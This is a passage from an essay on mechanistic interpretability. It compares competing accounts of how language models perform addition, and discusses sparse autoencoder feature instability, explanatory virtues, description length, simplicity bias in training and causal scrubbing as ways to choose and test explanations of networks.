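However, a small error isn't enough to justify accepting carrying as an approximate description of the network. Ptolemy's astronomy also predicted the positions of the planets fairly well, although planets don't move on the circles he proposed. We trust Newtonian mechanics as an approximation because we can use quantum mechanics to work out when it should hold. Similarly, we should accept carrying only if the network's workings explain why it fits in some cases and fails in others.

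Research on long sums suggests what a distributed explanation could look like. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, describes work by Wen and colleagues on addition with numbers of around ten digits. The models' mistakes tended to be off by one, because noise pushed a latent carry signal over the boundary between two digits. The carry in these models seems to be a continuous quantity, rather than the 0 or 1 of the schoolbook method. It usually falls clearly on one side of a boundary, so the schoolbook description works except when the carry is near a boundary.

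### Three accounts of addition in language models

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue in detail that language models add by partial rules. They mainly studied Llama3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, and found similar results in Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Their prompts were short problems in the four basic operations, such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers that the model reads as single tokens.

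The researchers used activation patching to find which components mattered. A few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the final position, where the MLP layers in the second half of the model produced the answer. When they held everything outside this circuit at its average activation, the right answer kept 96 percent of its normal score, on a scale where zero is the score with every component averaged. In each of these MLP layers, about 200 neurons, or 1.5 percent, were enough.

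They then plotted each important neuron's activation for every pair of numbers. One neuron was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded to whether a number was even or fell in a certain range. The researchers matched 91 percent of the important neurons to rules like these. They counted a match when the problems that most activated a neuron and the problems the rule covered overlapped by at least about 60 percent. For 226 − 68, many neurons each raise the score of 158 a little, and together they make it the answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models rely on neither a robust algorithm nor memorised answers.

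Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the problems covered by that type's rule by an average of 29 percentage points, from a baseline of 95 percent, and lowered accuracy on other problems by less. In Pythia, removing 25 neurons per layer, chosen separately for each problem, brought accuracy close to zero at every training stage examined.

These results show that the neurons matter for the problems on which they are active. The results are much weaker evidence that the network doesn't implement an algorithm, because removing parts of an algorithm would also cause errors. A neuron that is active when the result is between 150 and 180 must receive some signal about the size of the result. Calling the neuron a heuristic describes when it is active but doesn't explain how the network produced that signal.

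The account also explains the model's mistakes poorly. Nikankin and colleagues expected the problems that Llama3-8B got wrong to involve fewer heuristic neurons, but they involved more. The neurons' total support for the right answer was slightly lower on those problems, but that is nearly the same as saying that the model got them wrong.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They propose that the models represent a number a by its position on a line and on four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100:

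helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), …, cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

The matrix C converts these nine quantities into activations. A line combined with one circle gives a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, and they use the same name for the version with four circles. To add two numbers, a model would add their angles on each circle. For 36 + 59, this gives:

| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Combined angle | What it indicates |
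|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

The circle with period 100 would be unreliable on its own, because neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart and a little noise would change the answer. On the circle with period 10 they are 36 degrees apart. The line separates numbers such as 95 and 195, which fall at the same point on both circles.

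To test the representation, they ran GPT-J on a sum with a different first number and replaced that number's activations with the helix's values for the right number. Copying the model's real activations for the right number raised the right answer's score by 8.34 at the best layer. Using the helix raised it by 7.21, or 86 percent as much, while a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no relevant effect, so flexibility alone doesn't explain the helix's success.

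They then traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the final position. MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Twenty of the 448 attention heads reproduced 84 percent of the effect of all 448, and 11 of the 28 MLP layers reproduced 95 percent of the effect of all 28. When they kept only the top 1 percent of neurons and replaced their inputs with fitted waves in a, b and a + b, the model performed about 75 percent as well as it did with those neurons' real inputs.

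Kantamneni and Tegmark say that the models use the Clock algorithm, but they couldn't isolate the step that combines the helices for a and b. Early research on small networks left the same gap, and later evidence from such networks favoured the Pizza algorithm. Finding a helix for a + b doesn't show how the models combine the two numbers, because if they represent all numbers as helices, the sum would take that form however they computed it. The helix for the sum also had less effect in Llama3.1-8B, which got 98 percent of the sums right, than in the other two models, which got around 80 percent. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that this is because Llama3.1-8B has a different type of MLP layer, and they allow that the Clock may be one of several methods the models use.

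Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. They approximated the model's MLP layers with learned features and graphed which features influenced which others on a given prompt. They test such graphs by suppressing features in the original model. For this sum, the graph had two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the answer, roughly "about 40 plus about 50 is about 92". The other contained a lookup feature, active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, that promoted answers ending in 5. Combining the two paths gives 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

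They report that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, but this figure isn't specific to addition. A graph of a single sum also can't show how often the model adds this way. But the account does predict particular mistakes, because the estimate has to be within 5 of the true sum. If the true sum were 95 and the estimate were 88, the closest number ending in 5 would be 85, so the answer would be wrong by ten. Someone who forgot to carry would also get 85, but that mistake always makes the answer too small and happens only in sums with a carry. A bad estimate could make the answer too large, even in sums without a carry.

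### Whether the accounts conflict

Nikankin's account and the helix may be compatible because they describe the models at different levels. Differences between models can't explain the disagreement, since both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Suppose a neuron's input follows a wave on the circle with period 10, cos(2π(a + b − 5)/10). The wave equals 1 for sums that end in 5 and about 0.81 for those that end in 4 or 6. If the neuron activates only above 0.9, it responds only to sums ending in 5, and a researcher looking at this neuron alone would call it a heuristic. A similar wave with period 100 can produce a neuron that responds to sums from 88 to 102. A helix could therefore look like a bag of heuristics when we examine one neuron at a time.

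The same account could explain Claude's two paths. The line and the largest circle would give the rough size of the sum, and the circle with period 10 would give its last digit. We would still need to find these circles in Claude, and a lookup feature for 6 and 9 could produce the last digit without any rotation.

The disagreement is over whether the heuristics belong to an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues argue that the models' reliance on heuristics throughout training makes a separate algorithm unlikely. They may be right, but the heuristics could also be steps in one algorithm. If they all depend on a shared representation of the sum, replacing that representation should change all of them together, whereas no single replacement should do so if they are unrelated. The helix for a + b is a good candidate for such a representation, but Kantamneni and Tegmark didn't test whether it controls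 the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues classified.

The neurons' responses could also provide evidence. If a neuron responds to sums from 88 to 102 because it reads the circle with period 100, it should also respond to sums from 188 to 198, which have almost the same angles. It shouldn't respond to those larger sums if it estimates size from the line.

Later work on Llama-3.1-8B gives some support to a shared mechanism. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild*, the model uses the same base-10 addition for months, days and hours, then converts the result. To find the month six months after August, it would compute 8 + 6 = 14 and convert 14 to February, rather than adding directly on a circle of twelve months, as the small networks do in modular addition. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes an addition module that uses several circles in parallel, each giving the sum's remainder for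 a different period. For 6 + 8, it gets 0 on the circle with period 2 and 4 on the circles with periods 5 and 10. Those results also fit 4 and 24, so the module needs larger circles to identify 14.

Reuse across subjects is hard to explain if each rule applies only to particular sums, though the evidence comes from one model and three kinds of cyclic concept. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) accepts that this machinery can handle any kind of addition, but warns that calling it one mechanism hides "an interacting plurality" of parts. An algorithm can have many interacting parts, so this plurality doesn't count against the network implementing one algorithm.

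Other models may add differently. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained models on addition from scratch and found that how they split numbers into tokens determined whether circles appeared. A model that writes a long answer in several tokens has to compute sums modulo 1000, which produces circles. When the answer fits in one token, several strategies work, and the representation depended on the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights. Nikankin's and Kantamneni's prompts all had single-token answers, so we shouldn't assume that even similar models use the same method.

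Circles also don't guarantee that a model can add numbers of any length. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) examined a small Llama model fine-tuned on arithmetic. Probes could read the last digit of each number from its activations, but the last digit of the sum was almost absent. Even when the representation improved, accuracy collapsed on numbers with more digits. This is evidence against a general procedure like carrying, but the paper acknowledges that longer numbers also test whether the model can represent them. The model might have a general procedure and still fail because it can't represent the longer numbers.

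Deng reaches a conclusion close to Nikankin's in *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, a study of multiplication. Deng argues that models first learn shortcuts that use few input tokens, then more complex ones, and never learn the algorithm. But the order of learning is weak evidence for this. The last digit of 36 × 59 depends only on 6 × 9, so we would expect a model to get this digit right early whether it was learning shortcuts or long multiplication.

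The evidence on addition supports the fairly general claim that several models represent numbers at different scales and combine information about the sum's size with information about its digits. It doesn't yet show which algorithm combines this information, or whether all the heuristics are part of a single algorithm.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

With a language model, we have no well-organised network with the same behaviour to compare it with. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where such a comparison is possible. It comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the parents of each new generation from 15 pictures at a time. Each picture was the output of a small network that received a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returned the pixel's colour.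 One line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then trained a copy of this network from random weights, using gradient descent, to produce the same picture. The two skulls look identical. Since the only inputs are positions in the picture, the researchers could display every neuron's activity as a picture too.

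In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and different neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the twelve layers before the output contain irregular patches, and symmetry appears only in the final picture. Changing a single weight in the bred network can alter the width of the mouth or make the skull wink, whereas similar changes in the trained network distort the whole picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because separate pieces do a job that one piece could do, and entangled, because pieces that should be independent affect one another.

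A neuron that computes a bell curve from the horizontal coordinate has the same value at −3 and 3, so later neurons can use it to draw both sides of the skull at once. Someone who saw only the finished picture might reasonably infer such a step as the best explanation of its symmetry. That inference would be correct for the bred network but not for the trained one. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general problem as representations that are equivalent under observation but differ under intervention.

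The symmetry might instead be present but spread across neurons, so that a rotation would reveal it. To check, Kumar and colleagues looked for the main directions of variation in the activations and changed the weights in random directions. The trained network still looked disorganised. This makes a simple distributed encoding less likely, but doesn't exclude a more complicated one.

Each network learned only one picture, and training covered its pixels directly, so the trained network would have gained little from representing the symmetry of skulls. A language model can't learn every sum or sentence separately, so it gains more from reusing what it learns. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a network trained on many skulls might develop a unified representation, and leave this for future experiments. They found the same pattern in two other Picbreeder pictures they analysed in depth, but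 this is still a small sample of unusual networks.

Kumar and colleagues' evidence about language models comes mostly from behaviour. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but failed all three times with 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They take this as clear evidence that it used different algorithms for the two questions. But GPT-3 could have used the same adding circuit for both and failed on the animals because the circuit received a poor representation of them. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, say it is unknown whether a model's failures on equivalent problems come from distinct circuits or from different activity in a shared one.

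GPT-4 answers the animal question correctly. Kumar and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove its representation is unified, since it may just have learned more cases. They are right, but if failures count as evidence of fracture but successes don't count against it, behaviour alone can't test the hypothesis. We would need to compare the components that add pencils with those that add chickens.

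### Features that change from run to run

Explanations like Lindsey's describe a model in terms of learned features, so we also need to know whether the features are unique. Researchers often look for them with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations h as a sum of a few directions from a long list, called a dictionary:

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b

Each d is a direction, each z is the strength of the corresponding feature, and b is a constant. Training reduces the difference between ĥ and h while keeping most strengths at zero. For the two-unit network, a successful autoencoder would recover the directions for French, prices and quotation marks.

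Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared dictionaries of different sizes, which for GPT-2 small ranged from 768 to 98,304 features. When they added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, some improved the reconstruction because they contained information the smaller dictionary lacked. Others made it worse because they repeated information already there, but they could replace the features they resembled.

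Features in larger dictionaries can also be combinations of simpler ones, rather than finer parts. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions in the first one's dictionary, and it split a feature for Einstein into features that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Training for sparsity can produce such combinations. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six features are enough, but describing a blue square takes two of them. With nine features, one for each coloured shape, it takes only one. The autoencoder may therefore learn nine even if the model handles colour and shape separately. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing the dictionary size to suit the task, since no size they tried gave a complete list of basic features.

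Even dictionaries of the same size differ. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random starting weights. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run's dictionary had a direction within about 45 degrees of it (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). In their main setup, about 52 percent of features reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, while about 10 percent reappeared in at most 5 percent. Longer training reduced the share of unstable features to about 8 percent, where it levelled off.

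Removing the stable features harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features more often responded to fragments of words and punctuation, while stable ones more often corresponded to phrases and broader meanings. When the researchers repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although automatic methods could still produce convincing descriptions of the features. Checking whether features reappear therefore provides useful evidence that plausible descriptions don't.

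Gerasimov and colleagues also argue that the unstable features reflect something real. Individual features rarely reappeared, but as a group they occupied a similar subspace, or set of directions, in each run. That subspace effectively covered about 60 percent of the available dimensions, so two such subspaces would overlap considerably by chance. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one run provides better evidence, because it did almost as well in another.

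Gerasimov and colleagues then built artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which shared a two-dimensional plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the features they found in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. An autoencoder can therefore find the right plane but divide it differently on each run, though the researchers don't claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

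The circles that represent numbers could have the same problem. Suppose a model places the ten digits on a circle and an autoencoder has five features to describe them. One run might group the digits as 0–1, 2–3, 4–5, 6–7 and 8–9, and another as 9–0, 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8. Both describe the circle equally well. The explanation that the model rotates the circle applies to both runs, but one that gives the "6–7 feature" its own step depends on which run the researcher happened to use.

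## Simplicity and other grounds for preferring one explanation

When several explanations fit a network equally well, researchers need another reason to prefer one. Scientists often appeal to simplicity. Antoine Lavoisier, quoted by Dellsén, defended his oxygen theory of burning by saying that with it "all the phenomena were explained with an astonishing simplicity". But training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error, whether or not people find the result simple. Researchers would still need a reason to think that the explanation people find better describes the algorithm the network implements.

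### Explanations inside the network

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defends the Explanatory View Hypothesis, that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. It argues that a network that generalises has picked up regularities in its training data, and that its internal computations show how it gets from input to output. The paper calls an idealised account of these computations the network's "ur-explanation". A researcher's explanation is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's activations at each layer, whereas behavioural faithfulness requires only matching outputs.

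A proposed algorithm can meet or fail this definition. But comparing digits and carries with a layer's activations requires an alignment map, and the definition doesn't specify which maps to allow.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also set four conditions for a valid mechanistic explanation:

- It is model-level, meaning that it explains the network and not the software around it, such as a calculator the network can call.
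- It is ontic, meaning that it refers to things that really exist in the network.
- It is causal-mechanistic, meaning that it follows a chain of causes from input to output without unexplained gaps.
- It is falsifiable.

A strict reading of the third condition excludes the original account of the Clock, which left a gap at the step where the network combines the two angles. The ontic condition is harder to apply, because the dispute is often about whether a network really contains a carry.

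Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that researchers can find real things in a network. They adapt Hilary Putnam's "no miracles" argument, which holds that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least roughly true. They first argue that networks predict new data so well that it would be a miracle if their representations didn't correspond to anything in the world. They then argue that if a researcher's explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and the activations respond to interventions as representations should, it would be a miracle if the explanation were far from the ur-explanation.

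The argument about networks is plausible, but it doesn't favour any particular algorithm, since carrying and rounding both reflect real facts about numbers. The argument about explanations is itself an inference to the best explanation, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts that such inferences work for networks. An explanation's success can also have other causes. For example, flexible alignment maps matched an algorithm perfectly to untrained language models.

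### A list of virtues

An explanatory virtue is a feature that makes one explanation better than another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, collect virtues from several traditions in the philosophy of science and give most of them a formula. In the table, E is the explanation and x is the data:

| Virtue | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The probability of the observed data if E is true, P(x \| E) |
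| Precision | The expected value of log P(x \| E) if E is true, which is high when E rules out most outcomes |
| Co-explanation | How much better E predicts the observations together than one at a time |
| Fruitfulness | The probability that E gives to new data |
| Simplicity | Few entities, a short description or a short program |
| Hard to vary | No small change to E improves log P(x \| E) minus E's complexity |
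| Lawfulness | E appeals to general principles about networks |

They add consistency, falsifiability and the explanation's prior probability. They also treat unification as the expected value of co-explanation, much as precision is the expected value of log accuracy.

Co-explanation is the least familiar of these. Suppose a network gets ten sums wrong, each time by dropping a carry. On one explanation, a single component either drops every carry or drops none, with equal probability. On another, the network drops each carry independently with probability 1/2. Both explanations give each error a probability of 1/2, but the first gives all ten together a probability of 1/2 and the second gives them 1/1024. The first explanation has 9 bits of co-explanation and the second has none. Ayonrinde and Jaburi criticise circuit researchers for usually studying each task separately and so rarely looking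 for co-explanation. Induction heads, which language models reuse for many tasks, are an exception.

The physicist David Deutsch proposed that good explanations are hard to vary. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter is in the underworld. One could replace Demeter with another god and predict the same winters. The tilt of the Earth's axis explains the seasons without any such replaceable details. This is a good test for arbitrary details, but we can't use it to choose between carrying and rounding. A small change would break either method, and no small change turns one into the other, so both can be hard to vary.

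Ayonrinde and Jaburi define virtues as reliable signs of truth and refer readers to Samuel Schindler's *Theoretical Virtues in Science* (2018) for a detailed defence. The connection to truth is obvious for some virtues, but simplicity needs a separate argument. Accuracy and co-explanation are parts of the probability that an explanation gives to the data, so they already raise the explanation's own probability under Bayes's theorem. Precision makes an explanation riskier and raises its probability only when its predictions come true.

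### A true explanation that nobody wants

The explanatory virtues conflict in what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the straightforward explanation, a complete record of the network's arithmetic on a given input. It is accurate, precise, consistent and falsifiable, and it has no gaps. But it is extremely complicated, treats every input separately and uses no general principle. They conclude that it is a valid explanation but not a good one.

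They also say that it isn't fruitful. This is true of a record for 47 + 38, which can't be used to predict the output for 56 + 27. But by their formula, the weights are as fruitful as an explanation can be, because anyone who has them can calculate the output for any new input. The weights are a bad explanation mainly because they are complex.

The weights are a completely correct description of the network. If we prefer the description "it adds by carrying", we do so because we can understand and use it, since it can't be more likely to be true than the weights. Here we use simplicity to choose a level of detail, and the two descriptions can both be correct. When we choose between carrying and rounding, we want simplicity to indicate which one is true. That simplicity is useful for choosing a level of detail is no evidence that it can indicate which explanation is true.

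In their paper on the Explanatory View, Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts and goals. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly may need less detail than someone who has to guarantee its safety. Goals can sensibly determine how much detail an explanation needs, but if carrying and rounding are real rivals, which of them a network uses doesn't depend on the interpreter.

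### Description length

Different measures of simplicity can rank the same explanations differently. The autoencoder discussed earlier could describe three colours and three shapes with either six features or nine. The nine-feature dictionary is simpler by number of active features, because it uses one per object instead of two. But if all combinations are equally common, picking one feature out of nine takes log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, the same as picking a colour and a shape (log₂ 3 + log₂ 3). The six-feature dictionary is itself shorter, so its total description length is shorter too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that measuring description length instead of sparsity prevents unwanted splitting of features and gives researchers a principled way to choose a dictionary's size.

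The computer scientist Jorma Rissanen developed this approach in 1978 as the principle of minimum description length. It favours the hypothesis H with the smallest total

L(H) + L(D | H)

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and L(D | H) is the number needed to state the data D with its help, including everything it gets wrong.

Suppose a network adds all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. It makes 200 mistakes, because it drops the carry whenever one number ends in 8 and the other in 9. There are 199 possible answers, so stating one takes about 7.6 bits. Listing an exception takes about 21 bits, 13.3 to identify the sum and 7.6 for the network's answer. With assumed lengths for the three algorithms, the totals are:

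| Explanation | Bits for the explanation | Errors | Bits for the errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A list of all the network's answers | 76,400 | 0 | 0 | 76,400 |
| Adding without carrying from the units | 250 | 4,300 | 90,300 | 90,550 |
| Carrying | 300 | 200 | 4,200 | 4,500 |
| Carrying, except with 8 and 9 | 360 | 0 | 0 | 360 |

The list is accurate but too long. Adding without carrying takes fewer bits to describe, but it is too inaccurate. The clause about 8 and 9 takes 60 bits to state and saves 4,200. If the network had made only two mistakes, listing them would have taken 42 bits, so adding the 60-bit clause instead would have made the description longer.

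This works well for describing what the network computes, but rounding with the same exception would give the same answers. Suppose the rounding hypothesis takes 400 bits to state, 40 more than carrying. The usual prior gives each hypothesis H a probability proportional to 2^−L(H), where L(H) is its length in bits, so carrying comes out 2⁴⁰ times as probable as rounding. A slightly shorter program doesn't justify being about a trillion times more confident in an algorithm.

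The lengths also depend on the programming language. Translating between two languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters for a huge body of data but can easily reverse a difference of 40 bits. For modular addition, choosing the shortest program that produces the right outputs, as measured in an ordinary programming language, would have identified the wrong algorithm. "Add the numbers, and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more" is much shorter than any method that uses cosines at five frequencies, but the small transformers that learned this task represented numbers as angles.

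Including the activations in D would correct this mistake, because the subtraction rule doesn't predict the waves in the embedding and we would have to list them separately. The same applies to carrying and rounding. If rounding failed to predict even ten patched outputs that carrying predicted, listing them would take about 210 bits, which is more than the difference in length between the programs. The choice would then depend far more on the evidence than on simplicity.

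Another way to measure simplicity is by how much computation an explanation saves. In the compact proofs method, researchers use an explanation to write a program that proves a minimum accuracy for the network. A good explanation makes the guaranteed accuracy close to the real one and lets the proof be checked with little computation. For a network trained on addition modulo 113, running all 12,769 sums gives the exact accuracy but saves no computation. A shorter computation has to use structure that the weights really have, so this measure of simplicity doesn't depend only on how the explanation is worded. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs the most promising method they examined, but nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees this way for much larger models.

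Bayes's theorem also favours simplicity in one sense, even without a prior preference for it. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) quotes the physicist David MacKay's remark that coherent Bayesian inference embodies Occam's razor "automatically and quantitatively". A flexible hypothesis spreads its probability over many outcomes, so it gives less to the one that occurs. If carrying gives a patched answer of 83 a probability of 0.9, and "these units affect the answer somehow" spreads its probability evenly over 20 answers, including 83, then observing 83 favours carrying by 18 to 1. But this only penalises vagueness. Carrying and rounding can make equally definite predictions, in which case the theorem gives no reason to prefer the shorter hypothesis.

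### Whether training favours simple functions

The best argument that simpler explanations of networks are more likely to be true is that training favours simplicity. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested a version of this claim on functions that take seven bits and return one. Each function has 128 possible inputs, so a 128-bit string describes it completely, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) such functions. They measured a function's complexity K by how far a standard compression method could shorten its string.

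They first gave a ten-layer network random weights 100 million times and recorded which function it computed. This estimates the prior probability of each function before training:

P(f) = the probability that random weights make the network compute f

Simple functions were far more probable. P(f) was roughly proportional to 2^−K, where K is the function's complexity in bits, so each extra bit halved a function's probability. But the number of functions also roughly doubles with each bit. There are about 1,024 times as many 30-bit functions as 20-bit ones, but each is about 1,024 times less probable, so the network is about equally likely to produce a function of either complexity. If the probability fell only as 2^(−K/2), each 30-bit function would be just 32 times less probable than each 20-bit one, and the network would produce 30-bit functions 32 times as often.

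Researchers had found this bias earlier but could hardly change it, so they couldn't rule out that some other property made networks generalise. Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias by drawing the initial weights from a range eight times as wide. They trained networks with the strong and the weak bias on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and one picked at random would do no better than chance on the test. Networks with the strong bias made far fewer errors than those with the weak one when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

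They also predicted the complexity of the learned functions by combining the prior from random weights with how well functions of each complexity could fit the data. The predictions matched the main trends in the trained networks, which is good evidence that the bias in random weights influences which functions training produces. Networks trained on small sets of handwritten digits and photographs also generalised worse when their initial weights covered a wider range, though they couldn't do the full calculation for these networks.

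In the published *Peer Review File*, one referee called the main setting "extremely unrealistic". The researchers replied that physicists learn about magnets from similarly simplified models, and that calculations for infinitely wide networks gave similar results. That is a fair defence of the experiment as a study of why networks generalise at all. It is a weaker defence of applying the findings to large language models, and the researchers expect much of those models' success to come from other biases.

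### From a simple function to a simple procedure

Even if the result holds for every network, it concerns functions, not algorithms. Mingard and colleagues identify a function by its outputs alone, so they count a network that adds by carrying and one that adds by rounding as computing the same function. A bias towards addition therefore can't favour one way of adding over another.

Training's bias towards simple functions does support claims about which function a network computes. If a network adds correctly on thousands of random sums, "it adds" is a much simpler account of its behaviour than "it adds, except on these 500 untested sums". The bias makes the simpler account more probable.

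However, a network can compute a simple function with a complicated procedure. For example, the simplest function returns 0 for every input, and a network can compute it by doing a complicated calculation in its first nine layers and discarding the result in the tenth. A function's prior probability is the total probability of all the weight settings that compute it, including those that use complicated procedures. Suppose that of every 100 weight settings that compute a function, one uses a simple procedure and 99 use complicated ones. The function may be common because of those 99, and if training doesn't favour either kind, a network that computes it has only a 1 percent chance of using the simple procedure.

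Large networks can also compute simple functions. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) found that the network that generalised best had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one that could fit the data. The two skull networks also showed that a network with a disorganised internal structure can produce a symmetrical output.

Counting weights may not repair the argument, even if each procedure that uses few weights is more probable than each one that uses many. Suppose a network has 20 weights, and any weight that a procedure uses must fall within a particular tenth of its range. Random weights then produce a given ten-weight procedure with probability 10⁻¹⁰ and a given twenty-weight procedure with probability 10⁻²⁰, so the first is ten billion times as probable. But there may be more than ten billion times as many twenty-weight procedures, just as there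 are more complex functions than simple ones. The ten unused weights must also not disturb the ten-weight procedure, which could make its probability lower than 10⁻¹⁰.

Even if training favored procedures that use few weights, people might not find those procedures simple. Such a procedure can still take pages to explain in terms of digits and carries. To justify preferring the carrying explanation for its simplicity, someone would have to measure how often training produces each algorithm for the same function, then show that the measure of simplicity used to rank the algorithms predicts those frequencies.

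### The alternatives nobody examined

Dellsén regards abductive reasoning as a way of approximating reasoning with probabilities. We have already seen that the probability of carrying depends on how well undescribed methods predict the evidence. This can decide whether a researcher should accept the winner at all. Suppose a researcher gives algorithm A a prior probability of 0.3, its rival B also 0.3, and "something else" the remaining 0.4. The evidence has a probability of 0.9 if the network uses A and 0.5 if it uses B. The probability of A after the evidence is

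P(A | E) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.4 × u)

where u is the probability of the evidence if the network uses something else.

| u | A | B | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.36 |

A beats B by 1.8 to 1 in both rows, but A is probably true in the first row and probably false in the second. The change happens at u = 0.3, and comparing A with B doesn't show whether u is above or below that value.

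A preference for simplicity changes the priors. If the researcher thinks A is simpler than B and moves half of B's prior to A, the probability of A rises to 0.78 in the first row and 0.56 in the second. Both are above 0.5, so an unjustified preference for simplicity could determine whether the researcher accepts A.

More evidence of the same kind helps only against alternatives that predict it less well than A does. Suppose a quarter of "something else" consists of algorithms that make the same predictions as A in every test the researcher runs, and that this quarter has a prior of 0.1. Further tests may eventually rule out B and all the other alternatives, but the probabilities of A and these algorithms stay in their original ratio of 3 to 1. A's probability therefore can't rise above 75 percent unless the researcher finds a test on which they differ or has an independent reason to think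 that training favours A.

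## Testing the preferred explanation

A test supports an explanation only if rival explanations would probably have failed it. Researchers can't test an explanation against rivals nobody has thought of, but they can check for several common ways a false explanation can look true.

### Causal scrubbing

Most interventions test one part of an explanation at a time. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a way to test them all together. Any explanation implies that some differences between inputs don't matter to a given part of the network. Causal scrubbing swaps activations in every way the explanation allows, then checks whether the network still performs as well.

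Suppose the explanation is that a network adds two-digit numbers by carrying, and that separate groups of units hold the last digit of the answer, the sum of the tens digits, and the carry. For 47 + 38, these values are 5, 7 and 1. The test would go as follows:

1. Pick an input at random, such as 47 + 38.
2. For each group, pick another random input that gives the same value. The answer to 11 + 24 also ends in 5, the tens digits of 50 + 21 also add up to 7, and 19 + 56 also needs a carry.
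3. Replace each group's activations with those from its new input. Replace everything the explanation calls unimportant with activations from an unrelated sum.
4. Let the network finish, and see whether it still answers 85.
5. Repeat this many times and compare the average performance with the network's normal performance.

None of the three substitute sums has the answer 85, so the network would probably fail if the groups held something else. If the explanation also covers how the network works out the carry, the researcher swaps the activations that feed the carry in the same way.

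The researchers tried this on a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. They proposed that two attention heads check whether the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of both kinds, and that a third head checks whether any closing bracket comes too early. The string "())(" passes the first check but fails the second. When they added details of how the first two heads work, the explanation recovered 88 percent of the network's performance, on a scale where zero is the performance with shuffled labels. It recovered 84 percent when they added details of the third head instead, and 72 percent when they added both.

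More specific explanations allow more swaps, so we expect them to score lower. An explanation in which every detail of every activation matters allows no swaps and scores 100 percent. The score is therefore useful for comparing explanations only if they are about equally specific.

Causal scrubbing also exposed a gap in the usual account of induction heads, the attention heads that copy repeated patterns. In a two-layer model, a simple version of this account recovered only 35 percent of the performance. The researchers then revised the account to let the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one and to include some other pathways, which raised the figure to 86 percent. Because they made these revisions in response to the test, the higher figure isn't an independent check of the revised account.

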